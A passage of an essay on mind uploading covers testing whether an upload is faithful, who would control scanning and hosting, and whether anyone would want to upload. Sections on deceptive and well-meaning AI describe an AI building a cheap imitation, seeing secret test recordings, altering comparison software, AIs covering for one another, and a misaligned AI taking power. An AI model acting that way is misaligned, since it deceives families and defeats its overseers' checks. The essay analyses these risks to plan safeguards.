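Families can also mistake a faithful upload for a fake. Participants in the experiment by Shi and colleagues thought they were talking to a machine in nearly 30% of their chats with the real person. A faithful upload, new to its virtual body and upset by its own death, might well sound wrong to its family. If they then had it switched off, a person might die.

### What a passed test is worth

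How much a test helps depends on how often unfaithful uploads pass it. Let *p* be someone's confidence that the upload is faithful before the test, *a* the chance that a faithful upload passes, and *b* the chance that an unfaithful one does. After a pass, their confidence should be

*p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*).

The table starts from even odds. Except in the second row, the pass rates are invented.

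| Test | Faithful uploads that pass | Unfaithful ones that pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the family | 99% | 95% | 51% | 17% |
| A three-minute chat, at the rates found by Shi and colleagues | 70.5% | 44.4% | 61% | 35% |
| Brain activity that the builder has never seen | 99% | 10% | 91% | 1% |
| The same activity, if the builder has seen it | 99% | 99% | 50% | 50% |

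Passing the family's test raises confidence by one percentage point. An upload would have to pass 56 such tests without a failure to match the evidence from passing one test on unseen brain activity. That number assumes the tests are independent, but an imitation that convinces Ana's sister will probably convince her brother too. The three-minute chat is stronger evidence only because the imitations in that study were poor. Failing a test is more informative than passing it, so families should take a clear failure seriously even if the upload passes everything else.

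The result also depends on how confident someone was before the test. A person who gave the upload a 10% chance would be only 52% confident after it passed the test on unseen brain activity. That figure also assumes that imitations would pass the test 10% of the time, which nobody knows. A team could estimate the rate by having another AI build the best fakes it can and counting how many pass, but the estimate would hold only for fakes of that quality.

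### Recordings the builder has never seen

Researchers already check brain models against neural activity held back from fitting, according to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. For Ana, doctors would record from part of her brain while she listened to stories or solved puzzles, then hold those recordings back. Her emulation would later hear the same stories, and the same neurons should respond as hers did. A fair standard would be how similar her own brain's responses were when she heard a story twice, much as Park and colleagues compared their simulations with people's second set of answers.

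This test catches imitations because a model that only copies Ana's conversation has no neurons to compare. For the model to pass, its builder would also have to fake neural activity at places and times it could not predict.

The recordings would cover very little of her brain, though. Surgeons can place electrodes in people only for clinical reasons, and even the densest probes record several thousand neurons at most. Three thousand would be about one in 29 million of her neurons. Recordings from animals last minutes to hours, so they reveal almost nothing about learning over months. Different models can also fit the same passive recording, so a stricter test is to stimulate or silence chosen cells and see whether the model predicts what follows. Few healthy people would agree to that, and people already in storage can't.

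### Animals before people

Animals allow much fuller tests. A team can record from an animal, disturb its neurons, teach it something, scan it, and compare its emulation with those measurements. A cautious programme would work up from worms, fish larvae and flies to mice and monkeys.

A good mouse trial would test memory and learning as well as whether the emulated mouse walks and eats. The team could train the mouse in a maze before the scan and see whether its emulation knows the way. They could then teach the emulation a new maze and compare its progress with that of living littermates, which would test the update rules as well as the stored memories. No standard test of this kind exists yet. The 2025 report rated existing models from 0 to 3 on ten qualities, and none scored highly on all of them. It recommends that evaluations include behaviour in a body and responses to controlled disturbances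 as well as predictions of activity.

Success with a few animals would not prove much. If the process failed one time in ten, 30 tests on mice would still have about a 4% chance of all succeeding. Ruling out a failure rate of 1% with similar confidence would take about 300 mice. Mice also live only two or three years and can't describe their childhoods, so they can't reveal slow drift over decades or errors in autobiographical memory. Monkeys are closer to people but raise harder ethical questions, and testing each additional species takes more time. A perfect record with animals would show that the method works, but Ana's own scan might still have gone wrong.

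### Builders who check each other

A second team could rebuild the emulation from the same images with its own software. If the two versions disagreed about the wiring or responded differently to the same story, at least one would be wrong. Rebuilding would catch programming mistakes and careless tracing, but not anything the scan left out, because both teams would work from the same images. The teams would also need proof that nobody had altered the images after the microscopes produced them.

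Rival AIs could check one another's work much faster than people could. If each one missed 10% of errors independently, three together would miss only one error in a thousand. But AIs that learned biology from the same papers will share some mistakes. If every AI misses the same 5% of errors, adding more AIs will never bring the share of missed errors below 5%. AIs with similar goals might also cover up one another's errors.

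Researchers who study how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves are exploring similar ideas for AI work in general. In one approach, an AI criticises another's work and a person judges the dispute. This helps most when people can confirm a fault once it is pointed out. A person can see in an image that the software has joined two neurons by mistake, but nobody can tell from looking at a learning rule that it will distort Ana's character in 20 years. Experiments in this field also mostly use tasks where somebody already knows the right answer, and nobody knows it for an upload.

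### Methods that people can audit

The sceptic's first premise conflates discovering a method with checking it. An AI might need the equivalent of a million years of thought to find a learning rule that people could write on one page and test on living neurons. People could also require a process they can follow, with recorded images, published equations for each type of neuron, and no trained networks filling the gaps. Auditors could then confirm that the upload is an emulation and not an imitation that talks like one.

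People could check a random sample of neurons instead of every one. At the 3.5 hours per neuron that proofreaders needed in human cortex, checking 1,000 by hand would take about two working years. If they found no serious error, they could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of neurons had one. That could still be more than 250 million neurons, and a random sample could miss a fault confined to one small region.

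Rules simple enough for people to audit might make a worse upload, because the most faithful rules may involve thousands of interacting molecules. An audit can also confirm that the software follows its equations without showing that the equations are right, so people would still need the animal trials and the unseen recordings.

### An honest AI that is wrong and an AI that deceives

All of these checks work best on an honest AI that has made a mistake. Such an AI would help design them, report its doubts and stay away from the locked recordings. It could also predict how each mouse trial would turn out, so people could check whether the trials it called 90% likely to succeed did succeed about 90% of the time. The main danger is that the AI tunes the upload to pass the tests it knows about. People can reduce this danger by keeping some tests secret until the upload is finished.

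A deceptive AI might emulate mice accurately but build only an imitation of Ana. It might do this simply to save money, since a convincing imitation would cost far less to run than an emulation that needs 20,000 processors. It might gain access to the recordings or alter the software that compares them. People could trust a test of such an AI's work only if they ran it on equipment the AI didn't control, which becomes harder as AI takes over more of the world's laboratories and computers.

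Suppose someone thinks there is a 76% chance that the upload is faithful, a 19% chance that an honest AI got it wrong, and a 5% chance that the AI is deceiving them. Honest mistakes pass the recordings test 10% of the time, while a deceptive AI has seen the recordings, so its upload passes 99% of the time. If the upload passes, the chance of an honest mistake falls to about 2%, but the chance of deception increases slightly to 6%. Their confidence in the upload rises to 92%, and most of the remaining doubt is about the AI's honesty.

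If people already rely on the same AI for their medicine, food and defence, that last doubt shouldn't weigh much in this decision. A deceptive AI could harm them in countless other ways, so refusing an upload would hardly protect them. Checks would still matter because a well-meaning AI might not know enough. An AI may have an excellent record in medicine because doctors notice when patients who get the wrong drug stay ill. That record is little evidence that an upload's character will hold up for 30 years, which no AI will have had the chance to observe.

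The best evidence on whether an upload would drift would come from earlier uploads, once they had lived long enough for people to compare them with their past selves and with one another. Someone could arrange to be preserved and ask not to be run until 100 others had each lived for ten years without obvious drift, but those first 100 would not have that evidence themselves.

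## Who would control uploading

The first hundred uploads would spend their ten years in a data centre whose operator could pause, copy or alter them without asking. Control over uploading consists of four powers, which different parties could hold.

| Power | What its holder could do | Who would probably hold it first |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Decide whether, when and for whom uploading is legal | The state where the scan takes place |
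| The scanning plants | Decide whose brain to scan next, and at what price | The company or state that paid for them |
| The method | Decide who may turn a scan into a running person | The AI developer whose system worked it out |
| The computers | Pause, slow down, copy, edit or delete an upload | Whoever owns the largest data centres |

An AI company, a state, several states acting together, the AI itself or the uploads themselves could control scanning, hosting or both. Control of hosting matters most to the person uploaded, because people need a scanning plant only once, but an upload depends on its host for as long as it runs.

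### Who could hold each power

States would start with the power to permit or forbid uploading, because they already decide when doctors may help someone die and what may happen to a body. They could enforce a ban on scanning fairly easily, since a plant with thousands of microscopes and workers is hard to hide. A ban on running uploads would be harder to enforce, because from outside, an upload looks like any other computing job in a data centre. Owners could also move abroad. Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey expected that people might make digital minds at sea or in space, where fewer rules apply.

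Scanning is the step in uploading that depends least on owning the best AI. The microscopes needed to finish a scan in one year would cost roughly as much as the Large Hadron Collider, which European states and their partners paid for jointly, so several states could share a scanning plant. They would still need an AI, their own or someone else's, to trace the neurons.

The first owner of the uploading method might be able to monopolise it, because finding the update rules is mostly a one-time expense. After recovering that expense, the owner could charge less than any newcomer could afford to. Secrecy would protect the owner only until a rival AI repeated the work, which would take 3 to 12 months on the timetable in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. A patent would last about 20 years, but it would make the rules public, so outsiders could audit them.

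Whoever already has the most computers would have an advantage, because running one person would take about 20,000 processors drawing about 14 megawatts. An upload that couldn't compete with AI for work would need about $7 billion in investments, returning 5% a year, to pay its running costs. Its host could instead use the same processors for AI.

That gives the host a strong reason to pause the upload. Its complete state, about 3.5 petabytes, would fit on roughly $40,000 worth of hard disks at 2023 prices. The upload wouldn't notice the pause and couldn't object until somebody restarted it.

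### How control of AI becomes control of uploading

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how a temporary lead in AI could become permanent. The leader has the largest research workforce, so it makes the most inventions. Before others catch up, it can buy scarce materials and sites for power stations, file patents on an enormous scale, and influence regulation. In uploading, the leader might buy up microscope components, patent the update rules, and help write a safety standard that only its own process meets.

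They add that if growth speeds up, a small lead widens even when everyone is on the same growth path. Suppose the leader's output after *t* years is proportional to 1/(9 − *t*) and that of a rival one year behind is proportional to 1/(10 − *t*). The leader's output starts 11% higher and is twice the rival's after eight years. Under exponential growth it would still be 11% higher. No economy could follow the formula for long, since output would become infinite after nine years, but a lead could keep widening for as long as growth accelerated.

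MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that even dictators need supporters, who can desert them, and that loyal automated armies and bureaucracies would remove this check. A ruler who also controlled uploading could offer supporters centuries of life and threaten to withdraw the offer, and would not need a successor after being uploaded.

The experts surveyed by Caviola and Saad expect companies to lead in making digital minds. They estimated who would have made the digital minds that exist ten years after the first one, and where they would have made them.

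| Maker | Median share | Place | Median share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 65% | United States | 40% |
| Governments | 15% | China | 30% |
| Universities | 5% | Europe, including the UK | 10% |
| Open-source developers | 5% | Everywhere else | 10% |

The survey is weak evidence about who would control uploads. Respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system built by 2040, and their median estimate of the chance that a brain simulation would come first was only 15%. Of the 50 participants who disclosed where they lived, 42 were in the United States or Britain, which may have affected their view of China. The question was also about who would make digital minds, and a government can take control of what a company makes. Some respondents expected armed forces to make the first ones. The answers do support the narrower conclusion that these experts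 expect a few large owners of AI hardware to dominate, and uploads would need the same hardware.

### The AI and the uploads as holders

If an AI finds the update rules, runs the plants and manages the data centres, it holds three of the four powers in practice, whoever legally holds them. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who seize power with AI have to trust it, because they can't easily use other people to control it. This makes it easier for a misaligned AI to take power for itself. The same would apply to a company or state that relied on AI to run uploading.

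Uploads are the least likely to take control early on. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a response to Hanson's *The Age of Em*, warns that one upload could become a vast population of very fast thinkers, who would work out how to take all the income Hanson expected biological people to live on. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises the related worry that an uploaded person could be both very powerful and disconnected from humanity. Both dangers require uploads that are cheap, fast or able to improve themselves. Early uploads will be expensive and slow compared with the AI systems around them, and each will depend on a host.

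Uploads could still gain power through law, but they might not get much public support. Caviola and Saad's respondents gave median forecasts that, ten years after the first digital mind, 50% of citizens would favour basic protection from harm for digital minds and only 30% would favour civil rights such as self-ownership. They also describe an earlier study that asked members of the public to imagine that all relevant experts were certain that very human-like systems, such as whole brain emulations, were conscious. Most still doubted that these systems would have much experience. Uploads would have an advantage over other digital minds because some voters would be their children or old friends.

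### What could spread control

Power is still widely spread. Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company as much as 1%. If several companies had similarly capable AI, each could offer uploading, and people could choose their host by price and reputation. Cheaper computing would help most, since a person who cost $35,000 a year to run could choose among thousands of hosts. But Hadshar's forum summary, *New 80k problem profile*, lists the possibility that one developer gains a huge lead in capability. The first uploads would then have no choice of host when they most needed one.

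MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Both measures would help uploads, although neither was designed for them. If all the data centres are in one country, that country's government can switch off every upload, however many companies compete there.

Publishing the method would break its owner's monopoly and let outsiders check it. It would also allow anyone with a stolen scan and enough processors to run a copy of that person in secret. At first only large organisations could afford to do this, but more people could as computing became cheaper.

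An aligned AI might refuse to help its owners abuse uploads, or insist on giving others access, depending on whom it served. An AI that reliably did what one company's directors wanted would be aligned with them and would help them keep control. Alignment spreads power only if the AI also serves people outside the company, and its developers would have to make that choice before it became powerful.

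### What the law covers

Existing law covers the steps before uploading much more than an upload's life afterwards. Scanning a living person would kill them, so it would be homicide almost everywhere, except perhaps under an assisted dying law. Preservation has to wait for legal death, and McKenzie and colleagues report that no regulator has approved a procedure as a medical treatment. Of the 22 practitioners they surveyed in 2025, three expected a first approval by 2040, five expected it between 2060 and 2100, two thought it would never come, and eight did not know.

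The law would probably treat a running upload as software or data. In 2025, Caviola and Saad knew of no government or international body with a plan for digital minds, and they found no mention of such minds in the EU's AI Act or in the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 statement by governments on AI safety. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to move data they have supplied from one company to another. Most uploads probably could not use this right, because the regulation does not apply to the dead and the law would probably regard most uploaded people as dead.

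Some of the proposed protections come from debates about brain data. *Tech oligarchs on the brain* (2026), an editorial in the Norwegian Medical Association's journal, argues that technology companies must not claim ownership of information about people's thoughts, emotions and fears. An upload's host would hold all of that information. ORF (2026), an Indian think tank, discusses four rights proposed by Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. It concludes that these rights protect individuals but do not fully settle how to govern brain data on a large scale. A right to psychological continuity, for example, would not determine who should pay for the processors that run an upload.

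### Proposals and their strongest objections

**Public provision.** Governments could pay for the plants and the computers, as many do for hospitals, and choose patients by need or by lottery. That would stop companies from selling survival to whoever could pay the most. The expense is a serious problem, since running only 100 people on present hardware would cost $35 billion a year, but costs may fall. The strongest objection is that one government would then control permission, the plants and the computers. A state that jails its critics could pause an uploaded critic for a century and falsely tell the family that the machine was under repair. Public funding would be safer if independent hosts ran the computers.

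**International licensing.** Several states could jointly license and inspect scanning plants. The size of the plants makes this more practical than most controls on software, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could eventually verify and enforce treaties. They also think agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI speeds up research. The strongest objection is that the state with the best AI would have the least reason to obey. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published Hadshar's article, warns that powerful people might remove limits set by others once those limits became inconvenient.

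A right to move would let an upload, or a guardian chosen before the scan, order the host to transfer it elsewhere. The transfer itself would be easy, since copying 3.5 petabytes over a 100-gigabit line would take about three days. But the right would work only if another host ran compatible software and kept spare processors ready. The strongest objection is that nobody can prove that the old host deleted its copy. ORF suggests that emulation systems may need identity checks and protection against unauthorised copying. These could stop outsiders from copying an upload, but a host that controls its own machines could probably get around them. The right would therefore protect the transferred upload better than any copy left behind.

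**A ban until rules exist.** Only 8 of 65 respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey thought a moratorium on digital minds would be bad, setting aside enforceability. Supporters wanted time to prepare and thought delay would do little harm, since people could still benefit from AI that isn't conscious. That argument is weaker for uploading, because some people would die waiting, and preservation would currently save few of them. Opponents feared that computing power would build up during a pause and lead to a rush of digital minds afterward, or that a temporary ban would become permanent.

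The strongest objection to a ban on uploading is that countries and companies that ignored it would get ahead of those that obeyed it, and might work in secret with lower standards. A wider ban on the underlying research would be even harder to justify. The Scientific American essay considers holding back neuroscience and imaging until people understand uploading better, but concedes that these fields are also used in medicine, pollution monitoring and landmine detection.

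A narrower ban would let technicians preserve and scan brains but forbid anyone to run the scans until rules for hosts existed. The people scanned would lose little except time. But complete scans would stay in storage for years, and anyone who stole one could run that person without their knowledge.

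## Reasons to upload once aligned superintelligence exists

A sceptic could doubt that anyone would have a reason to upload, even if hosts are honest, people can trust uploads, and an aligned superintelligence can upload anybody who asks.

1. AI will do all useful work better and more cheaply than an upload could.
2. AI will cure disease and ageing, so people won't need uploading to stay alive.
3. People will be able to enter any virtual world without giving up their brains.
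4. Nobody has any other good reason to upload.
5. So uploading will have lost its purpose by the time it becomes possible.

The claim about work is very probably true. The claim about medicine doesn't cover the people who most need uploading. The claim that no other reasons exist is wrong, though several popular reasons fail.

### What an upload could earn

The sceptical 2026 memo's central estimate is that running an upload costs $40,000 an hour. If the upload works at one to five times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work costs $8,000 to $40,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so an upload of that professional would cost 40 to 200 times as much for the same work.

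AI is much cheaper still. In the memo's example, a language model writes a 2,000-word document using about 3,000 tokens (word fragments), which costs 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. An upload that needed four hours would cost $32,000 to $160,000, roughly a million times more. This comparison somewhat understates AI's cost, since current models often use far more tokens on reasoning than on the final text. But even with 100 times as many tokens, the model would cost $3 to $9, thousands of times less than the upload.

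If hardware prices halved every 2.2 years, the pace at which supercomputer memory has grown, the hourly cost of an upload would fall to the professional's wage in about 12 to 17 years. But AI runs on the same hardware and would get cheaper at the same rate, so only more efficient emulation could narrow the gap between them. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second is right, and engineers could compress an upload that far, it would need about 15 processors instead of 20,000 and cost $30 an hour. That is less than the professional's wage and about the same as the memo's figure for one running copy of a leading AI model. But Amodei notes that AI systems already read and write 10 to 100 times faster than people, so the model would get much more done for the same hourly price even if it were no smarter than the upload.

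Uploading would make a person less employable. Comparative advantage can let people earn a living even when somebody else does everything better. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still hires one, because her own hours are scarce. Amodei expects this to keep people employed for a while after powerful AI arrives, but he adds that it depends on AI being expensive at some tasks, or on people and AI needing different resources. A living person needs food, which is no use to a data centre. An upload needs processors that AI could use, so its employer would do better to run AI on them instead. Amodei also expects people to keep an advantage in physical work for a significant time, and uploads give up the body that provides it.

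The exception is work that customers want a particular person to do. Someone might pay to hear a dead singer perform new songs, or to consult the rabbi who married them. If that person is still alive, though, hiring them directly is cheaper.

### Centuries in a body

Most people who want to upload want to keep living, so the claim about medicine matters more to them than wages do. Amodei guesses that AI could double the human lifespan within five to ten years. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease* quotes his reasoning that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling to 150 would be "on trend". He called the idea "not at all crazy" at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

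The twentieth-century rise in life expectancy is weak evidence that ageing can be slowed, because much of it came from saving children and controlling infections. That lets more people reach old age but doesn't slow ageing. The person with the longest verified lifespan died in 1997, aged 122. Amodei concedes that slowing ageing differs biologically from curing disease, and that scientists might find a way to double the human lifespan but be unable to confirm within the decade that it works.

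A better reason to expect medicine to extend lives before uploading does is that partial progress in medicine is useful. A drug that adds ten healthy years is worth having and keeps its users alive for the next drug, whereas uploading helps nobody until nearly every part of it works.

Even with perfect medicine, people would still die in accidents. At a healthy 20-year-old's death rate, they would live about 1,400 years on average, and only about one in 1,250 would reach 10,000. In Flux's *The myth of mind uploading*, a critic of uploading gives the usual argument for it, which is that someone who could otherwise live forever might be killed by a drunk driver at 25, while an upload can keep copies elsewhere.

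How much longer copies would last depends on what could destroy all of them together. Let *n* sites each hold a copy, let each site have a chance *p* of losing its copy in a given year, and let *c* be the yearly chance that one event destroys every copy. If the owner replaces lost copies each year, the upload's average life is about

1 / (*pⁿ* + *c*) years.

Copies of an upload at three sites, each with a 1% annual chance of loss and no shared risk, would last a million years on average. But copies share their software, their owner's bank account and perhaps a government. If a bankruptcy, a war or a hostile host had a 0.1% chance of destroying them all each year, the average would fall to 1,000 years, less than a body with good medicine would last. The upload would outlive the body only if the shared risk stayed below about one in 1,400 a year, and few institutions have been that dependable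 for centuries.

The person also has to survive the procedure. If someone thinks a perfectly engineered upload has a 40% chance of being conscious and being them, it would have to last more than 3,500 years on average to give them a longer expected life than 1,400 years in a body. If doubts about the engineering lower that chance to 20%, it would have to last more than 7,000 years.

Waiting carries very little risk by comparison. A person who no longer ages has about a 0.7% chance of dying in any ten years, and could wait several decades to see how earlier uploads turn out. They could also arrange for a team to preserve their brain after a fatal accident. That would be a poor substitute for a backup, because the team would have to arrive within minutes and find the brain intact, but it would pose no risk to them while they were healthy.

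With good medicine, a healthy person has no urgent need to upload but still has a reason to do it eventually. Medicine for the living can't help people who die before it arrives or those already in storage with chemically fixed brains. Uploading is probably their only chance of living again, so their reason to want it is as strong as ever.

### Virtual worlds and minds that grow

Virtual experience gives people little reason to upload, because a headset or an implant could feed a living brain the sights, sounds and sensations of any world. A headset user could also take the headset off, whereas an upload could leave a virtual world only if its host provided a way out.

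But an implant can't change how fast a brain runs or how large it can grow, and some other reasons people give for uploading depend on those limits.

| Reason to upload | What an aligned AI could do for a living person | What uploading would add |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking faster | Do the thinking for them, or wait for their decision | More of their own thoughts per year, though only about five times more on present hardware |
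| Thinking better | Improve the living brain with drugs, implants or gene therapy | Room to grow beyond what a skull can hold and a body can feed |
| Understanding what AI does | Explain it at whatever level they can follow | A chance to follow the reasoning itself |
| Taking part in decisions | Consult them and count their vote | Taking part where events move too fast, or happen too far away |
| Travelling as data | Send robots and return the pictures | Arriving at the speed of light |
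| Using fewer resources | Make food and energy plentiful | A smaller footprint, if emulation becomes vastly more efficient |

The strongest of these reasons is the wish to understand. A superintelligence could tell people that a proof is correct, but they would have to take its word unless they could follow the proof themselves. Checking a proof usually takes much less ability than finding one, so a moderately enhanced mind might check a good deal of work that it could never have done. It would still fall further behind as AI improved, and the enhancement could change the person more than they wanted. Thinking faster wouldn't help much by itself, since someone who can't follow an argument in a week may not follow it with more time.

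Taking part in decisions is a weaker reason to upload than it may seem. People have votes because of their standing, so a slow thinker's vote counts as much as a fast thinker's. If the AI is aligned with the voters, it can wait for their decisions except in emergencies. People would need to upload mainly to take part in decisions made light years away.

An uploaded person could travel quickly as data only to a place where someone had already built a computer to run them. To beat a seven-month voyage to Mars, a radio or laser link would have to send a person's 3.5 petabytes at more than about 1.5 gigabits a second. Sending the data also leaves the original running on Earth, so people who regard the copy as someone else would not count this as travelling.

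For now, uploading is the wrong choice for anyone who wants to use little energy. An upload needs 14 megawatts, as much as roughly 1,400 Americans use for everything. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows much greater efficiency, but an upload would need to become over a thousand times more efficient to use less energy than the American it replaced.

### Digital people

Holden Karnofsky made the most ambitious case for uploading in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), published while he was helping to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He thinks of digital people mainly as detailed computer simulations of particular human beings, conscious and with human rights. He considers escaping death "small potatoes" compared with the other consequences.

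He starts with the economy. Digital people could copy themselves instantly and run at different speeds. Someone might make hundreds of copies to try different approaches to a problem, keep the one that succeeded, and let the rest retire to a pleasant virtual life that runs slowly to save money. He thinks an economy of such people could double every year or even every month. They might then spread through the galaxy, since they could live anywhere with materials and energy for computers.

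He also thinks digital people would transform social science. To learn whether meditation helps people, researchers now compare people who meditate with people who don't, but the two groups differ in many other ways. Researchers could instead copy a digital volunteer, have one version meditate, and compare two people who were identical at the start. They could also pay New Yorkers to send copies of themselves to live in Chicago, and let any copy who regretted the move replace itself with a copy of the one who stayed.

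His last example is permanence. A digital society has no ageing rulers or decaying buildings, and its designers could program its environment to resist change. This could protect a dictator's rule just as well as basic rights.

One reader's comment pointed out a gap in Karnofsky's argument. The reader expected uploading to arrive after decades of powerful AI, and wondered whether AI would by then be doing most of the things digital people were supposed to be good at. This is surely right for the economy, because AI can also be copied and sped up, and it costs less. AI could also make a dictatorship permanent without uploading anybody. Experiments might still require uploads, however. An AI might predict how a volunteer would respond to meditation, but a reliable prediction for one individual might need a model so detailed that it was effectively an upload of that person. Researchers would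 then have a reason to want a few volunteers, but most people would not have a reason to become one.

In the companion *Digital People FAQ*, Karnofsky explains that he expected advanced AI to bring uploading within reach. A reader made a similar objection, that artificial minds would settle the galaxy more efficiently than digital humans. Karnofsky replied that AI could do the settling, but if it stayed under human control, digital people might be important for steering it by reflecting on values, negotiating with each other and supervising the AI's work.

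Settling other star systems is the most durable part of the case. Settlers will have to make decisions without waiting years for an answer from Earth, and some people will want humans to make them. But this reason applies to a distant future and to few people. Karnofsky's term "digital people" also covers minds that weren't copied from a brain, provided they have moral worth and human-level ability. Such minds could fill a galaxy, and their lives would matter, even if no living person uploaded. His argument is therefore a good reason to care about how digital minds are created, but a much weaker reason for any particular person to upload.

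### Purpose when nobody needs your work

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom asks what people would do if superintelligence went well. He calls this world "post-instrumental" because human effort serves no practical purpose there, and people can reshape human nature as they like. In his *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander contrasts this with the "shallow" utopias of most earlier writers, which still have illness and scarcity but handle them better.

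Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists some of the purposes Bostrom considers, such as making the universe more interesting, honouring the traditions of one's elders, and seeking enchantment. A friend could also give somebody a purpose by needing that person, and nobody else, to do something. In Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, Hanson quotes reviewers who complain that Bostrom surveys the possible answers instead of choosing one.

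Uploading wouldn't solve this problem, because an upload would be as unnecessary to the economy as anyone else and would have no body to look after. But the problem isn't specific to uploading. If a life without useful work were pointless, a healthy biological life of 1,400 years would be too. Amodei doubts that such a life would be pointless. He spends time on video games, swimming and talking to friends, and it doesn't bother him that other people are better at cycling up mountains. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships.

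People don't need a reason to go on living as they are, but a healthy person needs a good reason to let a machine take their brain apart. The easiest one to give was that they would be useful as an upload, and AI removes that reason.

The remaining reasons to upload are things people want to do or experience themselves. An AI can cure a disease or prove a theorem for someone, but if they want to understand the theorem, be there when a ship reaches another star, or find out what it is like to have a mind ten times larger, they have to do it themselves. Someone might also want to live as software for its own sake, as others want to live in the mountains. These wishes depend on what a person wants to be, so AI's abilities don't weaken them. An AI that could grant them safely would make them easier to act on.

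Few people may feel that way, though Arena's reviewer expects more to than Bostrom does. The reviewer objects that Bostrom writes as though humans with their present bodies and desires would go on ruling a solved universe, and argues that any humans who lived to see such a world would change. If so, uploading may come to look like one of many gradual steps, and some people might reach something like it through implants without ever choosing a scan.

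### Whether a very long life would grow tedious

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that nobody should want to live forever. His 1973 essay "The Makropulos Case" takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about a woman who has been 42 for 300 years, thanks to an elixir. She has become bored, cold and indifferent. At the end she refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

Williams turns her story into a dilemma. Desires such as wanting to raise a child or finish a book give people a reason to go on living. If someone's character never changes, those desires will eventually run out, and everything that could matter to a person like that will already have happened. If their character changes and new desires replace the old, the person living in the distant future may share none of their current concerns, and it is unclear why they should look forward to that life.

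John Martin Fischer, the best-known critic of this argument, rejects both the pessimism and the opposite extreme. In the Mortality Matters podcast episode *Must immortality be boring?*, he argues that a life doesn't need death to be meaningful, and that immortality would not be much different from the life we have. Elsewhere he distinguishes pleasures people exhaust from pleasures they can repeat. Someone might climb a mountain once to prove that they can and never want to do it again. Few people permanently tire of music, good meals or sex if they space them out.

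Changing character is also less of a threat than Williams suggests. A ten-year-old shares few of the desires she will have at 60, yet she has good reason to want to grow up. She wants a life that develops in a way she could follow, and that kind of development could continue for centuries.

Uploads could escape boredom in unusual ways. They could pause for a century, or erase their memory of a favourite novel and read it again. They could also edit out the capacity for boredom, but Williams worried about this sort of change, and a person who could be content with anything might have lost what made them want to go on.

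Williams's argument is also about lives that never end, which neither medicine nor uploading can provide. Someone who fears tedium after 5,000 years has no reason to refuse the first 500, but does have a reason to make sure they can stop. In Karnofsky's optimistic scenario, the law requires whoever owns the server to stop running any digital person who asks. Unlike a person with a body, an upload that had grown tired of living would depend entirely on its host to obey that law, and to delete its backups as well.

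## How an aligned AI should answer a request to be uploaded

Some people will want to upload even though nobody needs them to, and others will be dying with no better hope. If an aligned superintelligence controls the means of uploading, it will have to answer their requests. It will be a steward, in a role like a doctor's but with far more power over the person who asks.

The steward knows much more than the person about the procedure, and may be able to predict whether they would regret it. It also controls access. A patient turned away by one surgeon can try another, but if one steward runs every scanning plant, a person it refuses has nowhere else to go. The steward can also sway the person's choice by how it describes the procedure. "A 60% chance of waking up" and "a 40% chance of never waking up" are the same odds, but people often respond to them differently. Suppose 70% of people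 would accept after hearing the first description and 40% after hearing the second. A steward that could predict both figures would be deciding how many people upload when it chose its wording. It could describe the odds both ways, some weeks apart, and upload only those who accept both times, which would be at most 40% of people.

### Four policies

The simplest policy is to grant any request from an adult who understands what they are asking for. Bostrom describes a heart patient considering risky surgery, whose decision depends on factors including their tolerance for risk, how much they discount later years, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon may come along. An AI steward knows more than the patient about future surgeons, but the patient is the better judge of most of the rest. A refusal from a steward with no competitors would also amount to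 a ban. The policy has two weaknesses. It needs a good test of whether someone is informed, and some requests affect other people.

A steward could instead grant only what serves the person's welfare. Surgeons don't remove healthy legs on request, and a steward shouldn't create an upload that it expects to be miserable for years. But to judge someone's welfare, the steward has to judge whether they would survive as the upload, so it would impose its own theory of identity on everyone. It might also press people to upload because of the expected gain in years, even if they are almost certain that uploading would kill them. If an upload would last a million years on average and the steward thought there was a 1% chance that the upload would be the person, uploading would offer 10,000 expected years of life, compared with 1,400 in a body with good medicine.

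In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to similar arithmetic in Bostrom's paper on when to launch superintelligence. He guesses that most ordinary people, if asked what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would think the question mad rather than answer 95%, 20%, or even 1%. A defender of the arithmetic could reply that people are confused about what they want. Häggström calls that paternalism. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he rejects a kind that gambles with everybody's life. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Since requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, he would settle for a solid majority of the world's population.

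Häggström cites no survey for his guess, but his point about consent applies even more strongly to uploading. An AI steward can ask each person separately whether they want to be uploaded and leave alone those who say no, while nobody could opt out of a launch of superintelligence. The steward doesn't need a theory of what people would want if they thought more clearly.

The third policy is to take only steps that the person could undo, which limits the harm from any mistake about the engineering or the philosophy. It rules out scanning methods that destroy the brain. It might allow gradual replacement, which Chalmers considers the safest method, if the steward could restore living neurons to someone who changed their mind. For a dying patient, though, refusing is also irreversible. The policy makes more sense for them if the steward chooses the step that leaves the most choices open, which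 may be to preserve the brain.

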